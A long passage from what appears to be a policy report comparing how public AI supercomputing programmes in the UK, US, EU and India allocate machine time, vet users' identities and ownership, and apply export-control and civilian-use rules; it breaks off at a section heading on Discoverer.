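In its guidance of 7 November 2025 for the Innovator route, which offered larger British awards of 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours, UKRI planned to have two reviewers from the AI and supercomputing community assess each application. By 8 December it had switched to distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's applications, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*.

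Each applicant agrees to review about five other proposals. According to UKRI's *Distributed Peer Review* (2025), Innovator applicants had four weeks to finish their reviews, and UKRI automatically rejected anyone who missed the deadline. If 100 teams apply, they produce about 500 reviews, compared with 200 if each proposal had two reviewers, and UKRI doesn't have to recruit anyone.

Applicants who review each other's proposals could mark down their rivals, so UKRI divides applications into two groups. Each applicant reviews proposals only from the other group, and each group has its own budget of machine time, so reviewers can't free up hours for themselves by giving harsh scores. Applicants from the same institution never review each other, and UKRI can reject the application of anyone who consistently gives low scores without good reasons.

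But when each group has its own budget and one happens to contain stronger proposals, a project that loses there might have won in the other. Dividing the applications at random would make a large imbalance unlikely if there are hundreds, but not if there are 30.

Reviewers' expertise is a bigger concern. UKRI hopes that a larger pool of reviewers will improve the expertise and consistency of reviews, but it does not match Innovator proposals to reviewers by subject. A specialist in language models could therefore review a plan for AI-designed enzymes. Five such reviewers might spot a padded budget or a vague goal but fail to recognise a dangerous experiment.

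Companies may also worry about showing their plans to competitors. Reviewers must keep proposals confidential, delete any copies and not enter them into generative AI tools. These rules may be enough for a university lab, but a start-up with one good idea still takes a real risk by applying.

After the trial, the UK government used distributed peer review for the much larger awards in the 2026 open access call. Under the accompanying *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026), reviewers should write at least 250 words of feedback on each proposal, and more on the largest ones. Between the trial and that call, the government used two appointed expert panellists for another large call, UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, which offered 200,000 to 1 million GPU-hours per project.

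### Drawing lots

All of these British routes except Rapid Access use partial randomisation, a lottery among proposals that reviewers have judged good enough. After the review, UKRI puts each proposal in one of three tiers, the lowest of which gets no machine time. Proposals in the top tier get time first, by lottery if there isn't enough for all of them. Those in the middle tier may then get what remains, again by lottery if necessary.

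Suppose one review group has 4 million GPU-hours to give away and every project wants 500,000. If reviewers put six projects in the top tier, all six win and use 3 million hours. The remaining million is enough for two more projects. If the middle tier has five projects, a lottery for those two places gives each a 40% chance. But if the top tier has ten projects, eight of them win by lottery and the middle tier gets nothing.

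The best argument for a lottery is that reviewers can tell a good proposal from a bad one much more reliably than they can rank two good ones. A lottery also avoids long arguments over tiny differences and gives lesser-known applicants the same chance as well-known ones.

In a tiered lottery, a reviewer's doubt about a project affects the outcome only if it moves the project to a lower tier, and a project in the middle tier can still win. Anyone who wants to stop a particular kind of research would need a separate power to remove proposals before the draw.

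### Government priorities

Ministers influence allocation mostly by choosing which subjects to favour. The UK government's open access call favoured six areas from its AI for Science strategy: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. Reviewers judged how well each project fitted these areas.

Staff from UKRI and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade make the final allocation decision. Both organisations can also pause a project's access to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". They promise to give as much notice as possible and to help with rescheduling.

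Elected governments pay for the machines, so it is fair for them to decide which public problems matter most. They can also respond to an emergency faster than a review panel. But researchers may adapt their project descriptions to fit the government's current priorities, or a useful field may get nothing because no minister thought of it.

Europe and the US set aside machine time for particular groups of users. EuroHPC JU gives up to 30% of its share of access time to industrial AI projects and up to 25% to AI for Science. These ceilings don't guarantee either group a minimum. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility reports that INCITE commits 10% of allocatable time to researchers within ten years of their doctorate, and that 14 of their projects won time in 2026.

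### What reviewers score, and whether ethics counts

Most programmes' published criteria call for a worthwhile project that needs the machine and can use it. The criteria differ more on ethics and on responsible research, which in British usage means thinking in advance about a project's wider effects.

| Route | Published criteria | Ethics or responsible research | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR research | Fit with focus areas, readiness, feasibility, need, experience, resource estimate | Not a criterion | Michael and Middelkoop |
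| EuroHPC Playground | Eligibility, technical feasibility | Not a criterion | EuroHPC JU |
| EuroHPC AI for Science | Excellence, innovation and impact, implementation | In the description of the call, not the criteria | EuroHPC JU |
| AIRR Gateway | Scope and novelty, outputs and benefits, fit with policy | Not a criterion | UKRI |
| AIRR Rapid Access | Scope, added value, compliance concerns | Only if it raises a compliance concern | UKRI |
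| AIRR Innovator | Scope, impact, capacity building, justified resources, ethics | One of five criteria, plus an unscored form | UKRI |
| AIRR AI for Science | Fit with priorities, ambition, need to scale up, ethics | One of four criteria | UKRI |
| AIRR open access | Fit with priorities, ambition, need to scale up, ethics | One of four criteria, within a single overall score | UK government |
| IndiaAI, 5,000 GPU-hours or more | Eligibility, hours requested, whether the user wants a subsidy | Not mentioned | IndiaAI |

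Only the larger British routes clearly make ethics a criterion. In the Innovator and open access calls, reviewers consider whether applicants have identified the ethical issues and explained how they will manage them. They give each proposal one star rating that covers ethics, ambition, need and fit, with no separate mark for ethics.

Under the Innovator route's scale, a proposal could score well despite a weak answer on ethics. It had to address only "most of the assessment criteria" very well to earn four stars out of five, so in principle it could ignore one. The *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* for 2026 is stricter, requiring a four-star proposal to meet the criteria in general to a high level, with only very minor weaknesses. A three-star proposal still needs to meet only most of them.

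A proposal can score well even if one reviewer sees a serious ethical problem. If four reviewers give it 5, 5, 5 and 4 stars and the fifth gives it 1 because of that problem, the average is still 4. The published scoring rules set no minimum for ethics. The guidance doesn't explain how UKRI turns star ratings into tiers, so staff may look at more than the average, and they could refuse an award at the final decision.

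The British calls lack the minimum score for each criterion that EuroHPC used in 2024. If UKRI scored ethics separately and set a similar minimum, one badly neglected ethical issue could stop an award. UKRI would still need reviewers who can recognise such issues.

Isambard-AI's funding terms do not fill the gap. The grant to the University of Bristol requires the parties to identify ethical issues with the funded project and get any necessary approval before the work begins. But the grant defines that project as buying and running the machine and managing access to it, and expressly excludes the research that users do on it.

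### Waiting times, demand and success rates

Published waiting times range from two working days to several months. The figures below aren't perfectly comparable, because some programmes count from the application and others from a deadline.

| Route | Size of request | Who decides or reviews | Published timing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR Start-Up | Capped; one machine for up to three months | Short review | Within 2 weeks | Michael and Middelkoop |
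| NAIRR research | Varies by machine | At least two reviewers, then a matching committee | Within 3 months, plus 1 to 3 weeks to set up | Michael and Middelkoop |
| EuroHPC Playground | Small | Eligibility and technical check | 2 working days | EuroHPC JU |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | In order of arrival | 4 working days | EuroHPC JU |
| EuroHPC AI for Science | Fixed award for six months | Technical and expert review | 1 month after a cut-off date | EuroHPC JU |
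| AIRR Rapid Access | 20,000 GPU-hours | One staff member | 2 weeks at most | UKRI |
| AIRR Gateway | 10,000 GPU-hours | One staff member, then a possible lottery | About 1 month | UKRI |
| AIRR open access | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | Other applicants, then a possible lottery | 38 days from deadline to earliest start | UK government |
| IndiaAI | Under 5,000 GPU-hours | Automatic | Not stated | IndiaAI |
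| IndiaAI | 5,000 GPU-hours or more | Committee | 10th of the next month | IndiaAI |

Cut-off dates can add a lot to the wait. EuroHPC's AI for Science call had deadlines on 30 June and 1 September 2026. A researcher who missed the June deadline by a day had to wait two months for the next one and could then wait another month for access. The Large Scale route for industry avoids most of this delay because it has two cut-off dates a month, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories*.

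NAIRR seems to have become slower at reviewing applications. When it opened its second call in May 2024, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility told applicants that they would get a decision by the end of the month if they applied by the 15th. By September 2025, the stated limit was three months. Demand may have grown faster than the supply of reviewers or chips, or the pilot may have become more careful about what it promised.

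Success rates are harder to find. The calls for NAIRR, EuroHPC, AIRR and IndiaAI give budgets, award sizes or deadlines, but not how many applicants usually succeed. The programmes do report totals for successful projects. Bruch put the NAIRR total at about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, or about 30 a month. Wood (2025), in *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, counted 2,334 EuroHPC projects that had received about 145 million node-hours since December 2021.

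That averages about 62,000 node-hours per EuroHPC project, although the total combines time on ordinary processors and AI chips. Neither programme's total includes rejected applicants, so the totals don't show what share of applicants succeeded.

The British budgets at least limit how many projects could win. The Innovator route had 2 million GPU-hours, enough for 40 projects at the minimum size or 13 at the maximum. The open access call had 8 million, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI could deliver in a year, and could support between 5 and 160 projects. If 60 teams had each asked for 500,000 hours, 16 could have won, a success rate of 27%.

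Demand for large awards now seems to exceed supply, since these competitions would not otherwise need a lottery. The evaluation of AIRR's early period, by contrast, found enough capacity for everyone. Small requests may be easier to satisfy, but UKRI also limits new awards on the Gateway route according to how busy the machines are.

The clearest case of heavy competition is India's search for companies to build national AI models, in which fewer than 1% of proposals won in the first selection. That figure can't be used as the success rate for ordinary users of IndiaAI's portal, because the contest was for a prestigious national role and the government later chose more companies.

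The missing figures matter for any plan to review applications more strictly. If a programme has spare machine time, an extra week of checks mainly delays the applicants. A programme that turns most applicants away can reject a doubtful project and give its hours to a better one, so research loses much less. Publishing the number of applications and the hours requested in each round would show which case applies.

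### Machine time for AI safety research

An allocation office can also make AI safer by favouring research on safety. The NAIRR Pilot did this in its first call, which emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". This covered work on testing AI systems, making them more interpretable, protecting them from attack and ensuring that they meet safety guarantees. Other subjects, including healthcare and the environment, had lower priority.

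The priority was applied through the first of six review criteria, which was fit with the theme of the call. Applicants with a safety project therefore had an advantage, but they still had to show that they could use the machine. The call didn't reserve a fixed share of machine time for safety.

This emphasis lasted only a few months. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility lists 13 focus areas for the call that opened in May 2024. One was research on "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy", and others included cancer treatment, farming, manufacturing and climate.

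By September 2025 NAIRR had cut the list to six areas. In Michael and Middelkoop's slides, the first area combines AI methods for scientific discovery with better "interpretability, security and trust". The word "safety" no longer appears. Interpretability, security and trust are also among the goals of the new operations centre that Bruch described in September 2026.

For many projects, the new wording makes little difference. A team looking for hidden malicious code in AI assistants fits under "security", and one studying what happens inside a model fits under "interpretability". A team that wants to train models to obey safety guarantees has a harder case to make, because the first call mentioned that goal directly and applicants now have to present it as a matter of trust. All safety projects also now compete with the whole of AI-driven science, a much bigger field.

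There appears to be no published total of the hours NAIRR has given to safety research. An outsider could estimate the number of projects and their computing time from NAIRR's website, which lists each project's title, abstract and allocated resources, but would first have to decide which projects count as safety research.

Isambard-AI has a similar gap between its stated purpose and its current calls. The University of Bristol's grant terms list AI safety research first among the machine's purposes, and computing for universities, non-profits and public bodies second. They name the government's Frontier Model Taskforce (later the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute) as one of those public bodies.

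The terms don't give safety research or the institute a share of the hours, and the published criteria for AIRR's application routes don't favour safety. AI safety is not one of the six priority areas in the 2026 open access call, although a safety team could try to apply under "AI for scientific discovery", which includes new algorithms and software tools. The Gateway route is more open to safety research, as UKRI's examples of suitable work include algorithms that resist attacks or can explain their decisions.

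Gateway's limit of 10,000 GPU-hours would cover 20 training runs of 500 GPU-hours each, like those in the NAIRR example. That could be enough to test a defence on a modest model, but probably not to repeat the experiment on a much larger one. For the larger experiment, the safety researcher would have to compete in a call designed for other subjects.

The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a grant scheme launched in July 2025, offered some outside researchers cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services along with money. Those credits add to the supply of computing time because they don't use any of Isambard-AI's.

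California's SB 53, an advanced AI law that the governor signed in September 2025, provides for a group to design CalCompute, a public research cloud meant to support safe and ethical AI. A report is due by January 2027, but the work depends on funding from the legislature. The law did not create any machine time for safety researchers to apply for.

If a government wants public machines to support safety research, reserving a small share of time for it would probably work better than listing it as a priority. INCITE already reserves a share for early-career researchers. Reserving 10% of the open access budget for safety would provide 800,000 GPU-hours, enough for 16 projects of 50,000 hours each. Hours that good safety proposals don't use could go to other applicants.

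Reserving a share of machine time for safety research would give applicants an incentive to call their work safety research, so the programme would need a definition of the term and reviewers who could apply it. The reserved share would also attract more projects that build attacks or bring out dangerous abilities in a model, which is a good reason to have people who understand the risks read the proposals.

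## Checking who the users are

Reviewers judge a proposal on its science and budget, and mostly accept the names on it without checking them. A know-your-customer (KYC) check is meant to establish who those people are and who they work for. The practice comes from banking, where the law requires it. Public compute programmes do parts of this check, usually splitting the work between the funder, the host site and the applicant.

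### What a full check covers

Suppose a start-up with four employees wants 10,000 GPU-hours. A thorough allocation office would check each person's passport or government digital ID and confirm that all four work for the company. It would trace the shareholders back to the ultimate owners, and check all these people and companies against sanctions lists. It would also record which country and network the team will log in from. If the start-up hired a fifth person during the project, the office would check them too.

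Ownership is usually the hardest thing to check. A foreign fund could own 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of a start-up. The fund's economic stake in the start-up would be only 36%, but it could outvote the other shareholders at both companies. An outsider can also gain control without a majority, for example through a veto or a large loan.

### Vetting by colleagues and host sites

ACCESS leaves much of the checking to principal investigators. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) requires them to vet everyone they add to a project and attest that each account belongs to the intended person. They must also make sure that no user is subject to a research-security prohibition from NSF or another federal agency, and remove people who are no longer authorised. Users must accept the policy again every 12 months.

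A professor can confirm that a new account belongs to her doctoral student more reliably than a distant office can. But she probably has no training in sanctions law and no easy way to find out who controls a collaborator's company. She also wants the collaborator on the project, which gives her a reason not to check thoroughly.

In Britain, UKRI requires each team member to have their own organisational email address and rejects Gmail addresses. It expects projects to carry out due diligence on their partners under its Trusted Research and Innovation principles, which are meant to keep international collaboration secure. For Isambard-AI, the University of Bristol relies on applicants' answers in any due-diligence assessment. The user's institution guarantees that those answers are accurate. It may send and receive data only from locations listed in the assessment and approved by Bristol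 or UKRI.

The guarantee gives Bristol a legal remedy for false answers but doesn't help anyone detect them. Bristol's access terms don't describe the questions in the assessment or explain who verifies the answers. They also state that special regulations control the use of the machine by "nationals of certain countries", without naming the countries. Bristol may check more than it publishes, but an applicant can't tell from the terms whether the regulations apply to a particular colleague.

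Isambard-AI's login system adds another check. Williams and Alam described its design in *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity* in 2024, while Bristol was still building the service. The principal investigator invites a user, who registers through their own institution's login with multi-factor authentication. The principal investigator then confirms that the person who registered is the one they invited. The new user will share the project's hours, so the principal investigator has some incentive to get this right.

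In India, users of the IndiaAI portal sign in through one of three national digital identity services, and officials verify their documents before letting them request computing time. India approves small requests automatically, so for those it checks the person more carefully than the project. The portal also lists a restriction on which network addresses can connect. Its published answers to users don't mention ownership or sanctions checks.

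### How the Department of Energy vets foreign nationals

The US Department of Energy does far more of the checking itself. Its *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order from March, sets the current rules for foreign nationals' access to the department's sites, information and technology. The order covers remote access, so a foreign scientist can need approval without visiting a laboratory. Berkeley Lab (2026), one of the department's laboratories, says that in practice the treatment of remote users depends on the system and the information involved.

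The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), which runs the Aurora supercomputer, requires authorisation for every user who is not a US citizen. Foreign nationals must supply a passport number, immigration documents and a CV, according to ALCF's *Request an account*. The principal investigator has to approve the account before ALCF staff process it.

The user's country determines how much further the check goes. The order bases this on birthplace, citizenship and employer, and applies the strictest category that fits. A Canadian who was born in Shanghai and left as a baby therefore counts as a national of China, as does a British citizen who works for a Chinese company. Permanent residents of the US count as foreign, but naturalised citizens do not, even if they keep a second nationality.

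| Group | Main requirements in the order |
|---|---|
| Countries not on the department's sensitive list | A CV for researchers; access for up to four years at a time |
| Other designated countries on the list | A check of government records, which can finish after access begins at many scientific user facilities; access for up to two years |
| Countries of risk, including China and Russia | A longer questionnaire; a completed records check before access |
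| State sponsors of terrorism | The same, plus approval by the energy secretary or a senior deputy for people who are not permanent US residents |
| Citizens or agents of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea at nuclear weapons laboratories | No access without a waiver that the department certifies to Congress |

For the records check, the department's intelligence office asks other US agencies whether they hold information on the person. The order recommends applying at least 45 days ahead. Berkeley Lab recommends 60 days for people from countries on the sensitive list, says reviews take almost that long, and offers no way to speed them up. Jefferson Lab (2025), another department laboratory, warned its partners in December that vetting would take longer for nationals of Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Syria, Belarus, Russia and China.

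A 60-day wait for the check is bearable for a year-long project on Aurora but would ruin a short one. If Britain adopted the same check for its Gateway route, which gives teams three months to use their compute hours, someone who joined on the first day would miss about two-thirds of the project.

The department repeats its checks more systematically than most public compute programmes. Foreign nationals must report a change of job within 30 days. If a laboratory learns something new and relevant about a user, it has 30 days to decide whether to continue, suspend or end their access. If it suspends access, it has another 45 days to make a final decision. Records checks expire after two years. According to Berkeley Lab, approval at one laboratory doesn't carry over to another, so a scientist who uses machines at two sites may need two approvals.

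The order also requires a review that considers the subject of the work. The department keeps a "risk matrix" of emerging technologies it wants to protect, mainly for economic and scientific competitiveness. If someone from a country of risk wants access to a restricted area in the matrix, the laboratory must explain how the access benefits the US, and an under secretary or their designee must approve it.

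However, the order exempts research under a user agreement at the Office of Science's user facilities, which include the supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge. A Chinese citizen who applies to use Aurora in the ordinary way still needs a records check, but not the senior review of whether the subject is too sensitive. The exemption makes sense for open science, since the department built these facilities for outside researchers, but it means the department's most demanding review of a person and their subject together mostly does not apply to its largest public machines.

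### The Genesis Mission's unfinished vetting plan

The Genesis Mission could bring those machines, the department's data and its AI models onto one platform. President Trump's November 2025 order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), told the energy secretary to set up procedures that ensure "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" for users and collaborators. It also called for uniform and stringent rules on outside access to data, models and computing.

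The order set no deadline for the vetting procedures, though it did for several other tasks, such as 90 days to identify available computers and 270 days to try to demonstrate a first version of the platform. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, includes how to vet users among the details that the government still had to work out.

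Four months after the order, the Department of Energy was still working out how to vet users. A slide in its *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) mentions an expert group that "is devising cybersecurity and user vetting plan". The first funding round soon gave 342 organisations access to the platform's shared computing environment, the American Science Cloud, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). The organisations include universities, private companies and national laboratories.

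Access is narrower than that number suggests. According to American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it is limited for now to teams with a first-phase Genesis award and approval to use the platform's gateway to AI models. American Science Cloud's *Getting Started* says that each person applies for an account through a laboratory login or a separate form. After the application is reviewed, the principal investigator or a deputy decides whether that person can join the project.

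The guide doesn't explain what the account review looks for, and the department does not appear to have published the expert group's plan. The foreign-national order presumably applies, because it covers remote use of the department's technology, but the guide doesn't mention it. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of warning signs would help people evade the review. But the department could say which documents it requires, how long the wait usually is and how to appeal, without revealing much about how it screens people. A start-up needs at least this information to decide whether to put a foreign engineer on its team.

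### Ownership checks in Europe

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking carries out an ownership control assessment of bidders for AI Gigafactories. Officials examine every layer of ownership, special voting rights, the make-up of the board, and commercial or financial links that could give an outsider decisive influence. The tender also has rules for what happens if control changes during the contract.

For users, each bidder must instead describe a "robust screening mechanism" for access requests. Each Gigafactory's public governance body will monitor what types of user the facility admits and how well the screening works, and can suggest further measures. The tender doesn't set minimum documents or an ownership threshold for this screening, so one Gigafactory could trace every customer's owners while another accepts a signed declaration.

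The screening has to cover the whole facility, including capacity that cloud companies buy and resell. Suppose a large American cloud company buys capacity on 20,000 of a Gigafactory's chips and resells it to 500 businesses. The Gigafactory has to screen those 500 businesses, although the cloud company may be the only one that knows their names. This would be very hard without a contract that requires the cloud company to hand over that information or do the checks itself to an agreed standard.

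### Comparison with commercial clouds

Egan and Heim proposed KYC for commercial AI computing in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They were concerned that American export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but left Chinese companies free to rent similar chips over the internet. Their scheme would apply only to customers who use enough computing to develop the most advanced models.

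The US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 AI order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025.

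The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department control foreign users' remote access to advanced chips much as it controls exports of the chips themselves. The bill isn't limited to commercial clouds, so it might also affect public machines. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

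Cloud companies have to obey sanctions, and a customer who wants thousands of chips normally goes through contract negotiations and a credit check. A small customer can often start with an email address, a phone number and a payment card. The table shows what the public programmes check. A dash means the access rules described here don't include such a check.

| Programme | Identity | Affiliation | Sanctions or nationality | Place of login | Changes to the team |
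|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS | Principal investigator attests to each account | Employer's email address | Principal investigator checks for research-security prohibitions | — | Principal investigator adds and removes users |
| Isambard-AI | Institutional login | Named institutions only | Bristol considers sanctions and export rules | Approved locations for data | Principal investigator invites and confirms users |
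| Argonne supercomputers | Passport number for foreign nationals | Employer's name; CV for foreign nationals | Government records check for listed countries | — | Foreign nationals report job changes within 30 days |
| IndiaAI | Government digital login | Officials verify documents | — | Approved network addresses | — |
| American Science Cloud | Laboratory login or reviewed application | Genesis award | No published criteria | — | Principal investigator or deputy approves members |

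Public programmes generally check individuals more strictly than cloud companies do. An anonymous person with a credit card can't get onto Isambard-AI, and the Department of Energy asks users for more information than almost any cloud company would. But public programmes often have weaker financial checks, because a free allocation leaves no payment trail. An investigator can trace a cloud customer's payments to a bank that has done its own know-your-customer checks. India has some of both safeguards, because its users log in with a government identity and then pay a private supplier.

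None of these programmes publishes a thorough check on who owns the companies that use its machine. This may not matter much for university projects, but it matters more as programmes such as AIRR and the AI Factories bring in start-ups, whose investors can change with each funding round.

### How identity checks fail

Delegated vetting fails when the person responsible doesn't know enough or doesn't want to know. Oak Ridge's computing facility (OLCF) limits this risk with a rule that the principal investigator can't override. Under its *Industry PI Agreement* (2024), the principal investigator authorises each account application from the team, but the facility denies access to applicants from a list of countries that includes Cuba and Iran. ACCESS could similarly check every new user's name and employer against government lists itself, and ask the principal investigator to confirm only what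 a colleague would know.

Accounts can be shared or stolen even after a thorough identity check. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) bans group accounts and the sharing of accounts or login tokens. Isambard-AI is designed to issue login certificates that expire quickly, so a stolen one soon becomes useless. These measures work well against thieves, but not against a legitimate user who runs someone else's code as a favour, because the login is genuine and the person who benefits never appears in the records.

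Teams also change without reporting it. Suppose a researcher leaves a university for a company that couldn't have got access, and her account stays open. Running 100 chips nonstop, she could use 72,000 GPU-hours in the 30 days the Department of Energy gives foreign nationals to report a new job. That is more than seven Gateway awards. Having users log in through their employer's system can close most of this gap, because her access should end when the university shuts down her account, but it won't help if the university is slow to do so.

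### Nationality as a stand-in for risk

The US debate about users has focused mostly on nationality. In the 2023 financial year, more than 8,000 of the roughly 40,000 foreign users of the Department of Energy's laboratories were citizens of China or Russia, according to the American Institute of Physics. In a letter to the energy secretary (U.S. Senate, 2026), Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee cited more than 5,000 instances of Chinese nationals using the laboratories' facilities in person or remotely in the 2025 financial year. They called this a "systemic exposure".

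These figures measure access, and the senators did not estimate how many of those users had taken anything. Suppose 5,000 people from one country use the laboratories and five of them are stealing research. A ban on users from that country would stop those five but also exclude 4,995 people who had done nothing wrong. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on how much the five could steal and whether a records check would have caught them.

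Good evidence shows that espionage has done serious damage. According to a CIA finding reported by The Washington Times (2026), China obtained secrets about all deployed US warheads by spying on the nuclear weapons laboratories in the 1990s. But the law now bars Chinese citizens from non-public areas of those laboratories. This spying is weaker evidence for a ban at Argonne or Oak Ridge, where outside researchers use the supercomputers mostly for open science.

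Paul Dabbar, a former under secretary for science at the department, argued at a congressional hearing for extending the ban anyway, according to the technology news site MeriTalk. Its account also includes an allegation that Chinese nationals took information from the laboratories and used it to build advanced military technology.

The senators' best argument is that China could coerce scientists. Its National Intelligence Law obliges citizens to cooperate with its intelligence services wherever they live, so an honest scientist with family in China could become a risk that an interview or a check of their record wouldn't reveal. This is a reason to consider citizenship, but a weaker reason to consider birthplace, as the department does, because people who settle abroad and take another citizenship lose their Chinese one.

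When senators proposed a wider ban, the department's spokesperson told AIP that the restriction "would have a significant impact on our national laboratories" and pointed to the role of foreign nationals in its research. Broad suspicion can also drive away people who aren't banned. Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), and 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. The survey can't show how much of that fear came from laboratory vetting rather than prosecutions and general hostility.

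Congress may take the decision away from the department. A draft of the *GATE Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would stop national laboratories from admitting nationals of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It defines access to include information and technology as well as buildings, so it could exclude people who only log in remotely. According to the Washington Free Beacon, the energy secretary could grant a waiver if the benefits of access outweighed the security and economic risks.

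The case for tighter limits is stronger for the Genesis Mission than for a single scientific supercomputer. Genesis involves all 17 national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons, so a mistake in its access controls could expose much more than one project's data. In January, Cotton and 11 other senators asked the department to prevent Chinese access to the mission's work, MeriTalk reported. But the department could restrict only the sensitive datasets and models and leave the rest open to people who pass a records check.

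For ordinary scientific computing, it seems better to use nationality to decide whom to check more closely than to decide whom to give access. The department's order does roughly this outside the weapons laboratories. But the order doesn't apply to US citizens, so an American secretly working for a foreign government can get an account on Aurora without the order requiring a records check.

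## Applying export-control and civilian-use rules

A user who has passed an identity check can still use an approved account to break export-control law, which requires a licence before listed goods, software or knowledge reach certain countries, people or uses. Many of the listed items are "dual-use", which in export law means they have both civilian and military applications. Some host sites go further than the law and bar military work on the machine through a civilian-use clause in the contract.

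### How export control reaches a shared machine

Users transfer software and data off supercomputers all the time, and under EU law these transfers can be exports. If a German team keeps controlled design software on a machine in Bavaria and a colleague in Brazil downloads a copy, that is an export even though nothing was physically shipped. Putting the software online for someone outside the EU can also count.

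If a foreign user runs a job remotely and takes away only the results, export controls on the chips themselves may not apply, because governments wrote most of these rules to cover the transfer of items. The Remote Access Security Act would close that gap in American law.

Isambard-AI users have to follow American export rules as well as British ones. US law continues to apply to many American chips and software after they are sold abroad. The University of Bristol tells users that compliance is "especially important" when they log in from outside the UK.

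Knowledge can be an export too. The Leibniz-Rechenzentrum (LRZ) runs supercomputers for researchers at Garching, near Munich, and its *Principal Investigator’s Agreement for Access to HPC resources* lists documents, personal communication, presentations, email and cloud computing among the ways to export knowledge.

US law can treat sharing controlled source code within a single office as an export. If a professor in Ohio shows such code to a Belarusian postdoc, it counts as an export to Belarus, unless the postdoc is a US permanent resident.

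An item can also need an export licence even if it isn't on a control list. Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation can require one if the recipient may want the item for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. For example, an ordinary image-recognition program could need a licence if the buyer plans to put it in missiles for an embargoed country's army.

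### The exemption for basic and published research

Most academic users will never apply for a licence, because export law largely exempts basic research and published information. LRZ's agreement uses the German export-control office's definition of basic research as experimental or theoretical work that seeks new knowledge about general principles and does not mainly aim at a specific practical goal or use.

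The American exemption for "fundamental research" depends more on openness, covering research whose results scientists would ordinarily publish and share widely, as long as they haven't accepted secrecy restrictions. A practical project can therefore qualify in the US even if it would not count as basic research in Germany, although the German controls usually stop applying once the results are published.

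Much AI work fits one exemption or the other. AI researchers routinely publish their papers and code, and often their trained models. Public compute programmes also push them to publish. ACCESS awards machine time for "open research intended for publication". The 2021 EuroHPC law requires users to share what they learn through open science, except for small and medium-sized firms working on private innovation.

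The exemption covers the results of research, but not necessarily the software or data that a team brings to the machine. Suppose two groups each have 5,000 GPU-hours. One studies why vision models fail in fog and publishes everything. The other uses a manufacturer's confidential sensor data to build a navigation system and keeps the trained model secret. The first group can probably rely on the exemption, while the second needs to check the control lists for both the data and the model.

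Publishing a model also makes it available to every army, including those under embargo. Yet publication takes most models outside export control. The exemption protects academic freedom and does not mean the work is safe.

### Leaving the judgement to users

ACCESS and Isambard-AI put the whole duty of compliance on the user. ACCESS makes users responsible for finding out, with their government, employer and the host site, which rules apply to their work and data. The ACCESS policy doesn't require them to record the answer or show it to anyone before they start.

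Bristol's terms are harsher. They make the user's institution "wholly responsible" for complying with British and American export control and with the UK's Trusted Research principles, both for the project's output and for everyone who gets access to the machine. The institution must also cover Bristol's costs if a third party brings a claim over its use of the machine, while Bristol limits most of its own liability to £1,000.

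The same clause covers the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets the British government review and block deals that threaten national security. Those deals can involve intellectual property as well as whole companies. A university that trains a model on Isambard-AI and then sells the rights to a foreign buyer might therefore face a government review long after its access to the machine has ended.

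It makes sense to give users this duty because they know their code, data and collaborators far better than the host site does. A large university usually has an export-control office that can help, but a start-up with four employees probably doesn't. The arrangement works badly for users who don't realise that the rules might apply to their work, because the ACCESS policy includes no step at which someone else would raise the question. On Isambard-AI, it might come up if Bristol carries out a due-diligence assessment, although the access terms don't list the assessment's questions.

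### The project leader's declaration at LRZ

LRZ makes the principal investigator sign a page-long declaration. It starts with an acknowledgement that results from a supercomputer may fall under European export control. The investigator then guarantees not to use the machine "in an abusive manner", in particular for research on any of these topics:

- atomic, biological or chemical weapons
- missiles and unmanned aerial vehicles
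- weapons, ammunition or armaments in general
- building or operating nuclear facilities
- special equipment for intercepting communications
- goods for executions, torture or other cruel treatment

If a team member is a citizen of a country under an arms embargo, the investigator also affirms that the project's results have no connection with the military uses described in Article 4. This requirement depends on citizenship, so it applies even if the team member is a Belarusian who has lived in Munich for 20 years. Whatever the team's citizenship, the project leader must promise to tell LRZ about any relevant change in the research topic.

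The form's main strength is that it shows the investigator a list of specific subjects. A professor who would click past a general promise to obey the law may stop at the words "unmanned aerial vehicles". But the list is crude. Read literally, it covers drones that count seabirds and research on nuclear power station safety, and the investigator has to decide whether such work is "abusive". The form exempts basic research, but that may not cover a project to make a particular reactor safer, because the project has a practical goal.

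The agreement gives no procedure for checking the answers, though LRZ may well have one. A signed false statement would make it easier to hold someone responsible, but a project leader who misunderstands the rules could sign one in good faith.

### The military ban at Discoverer

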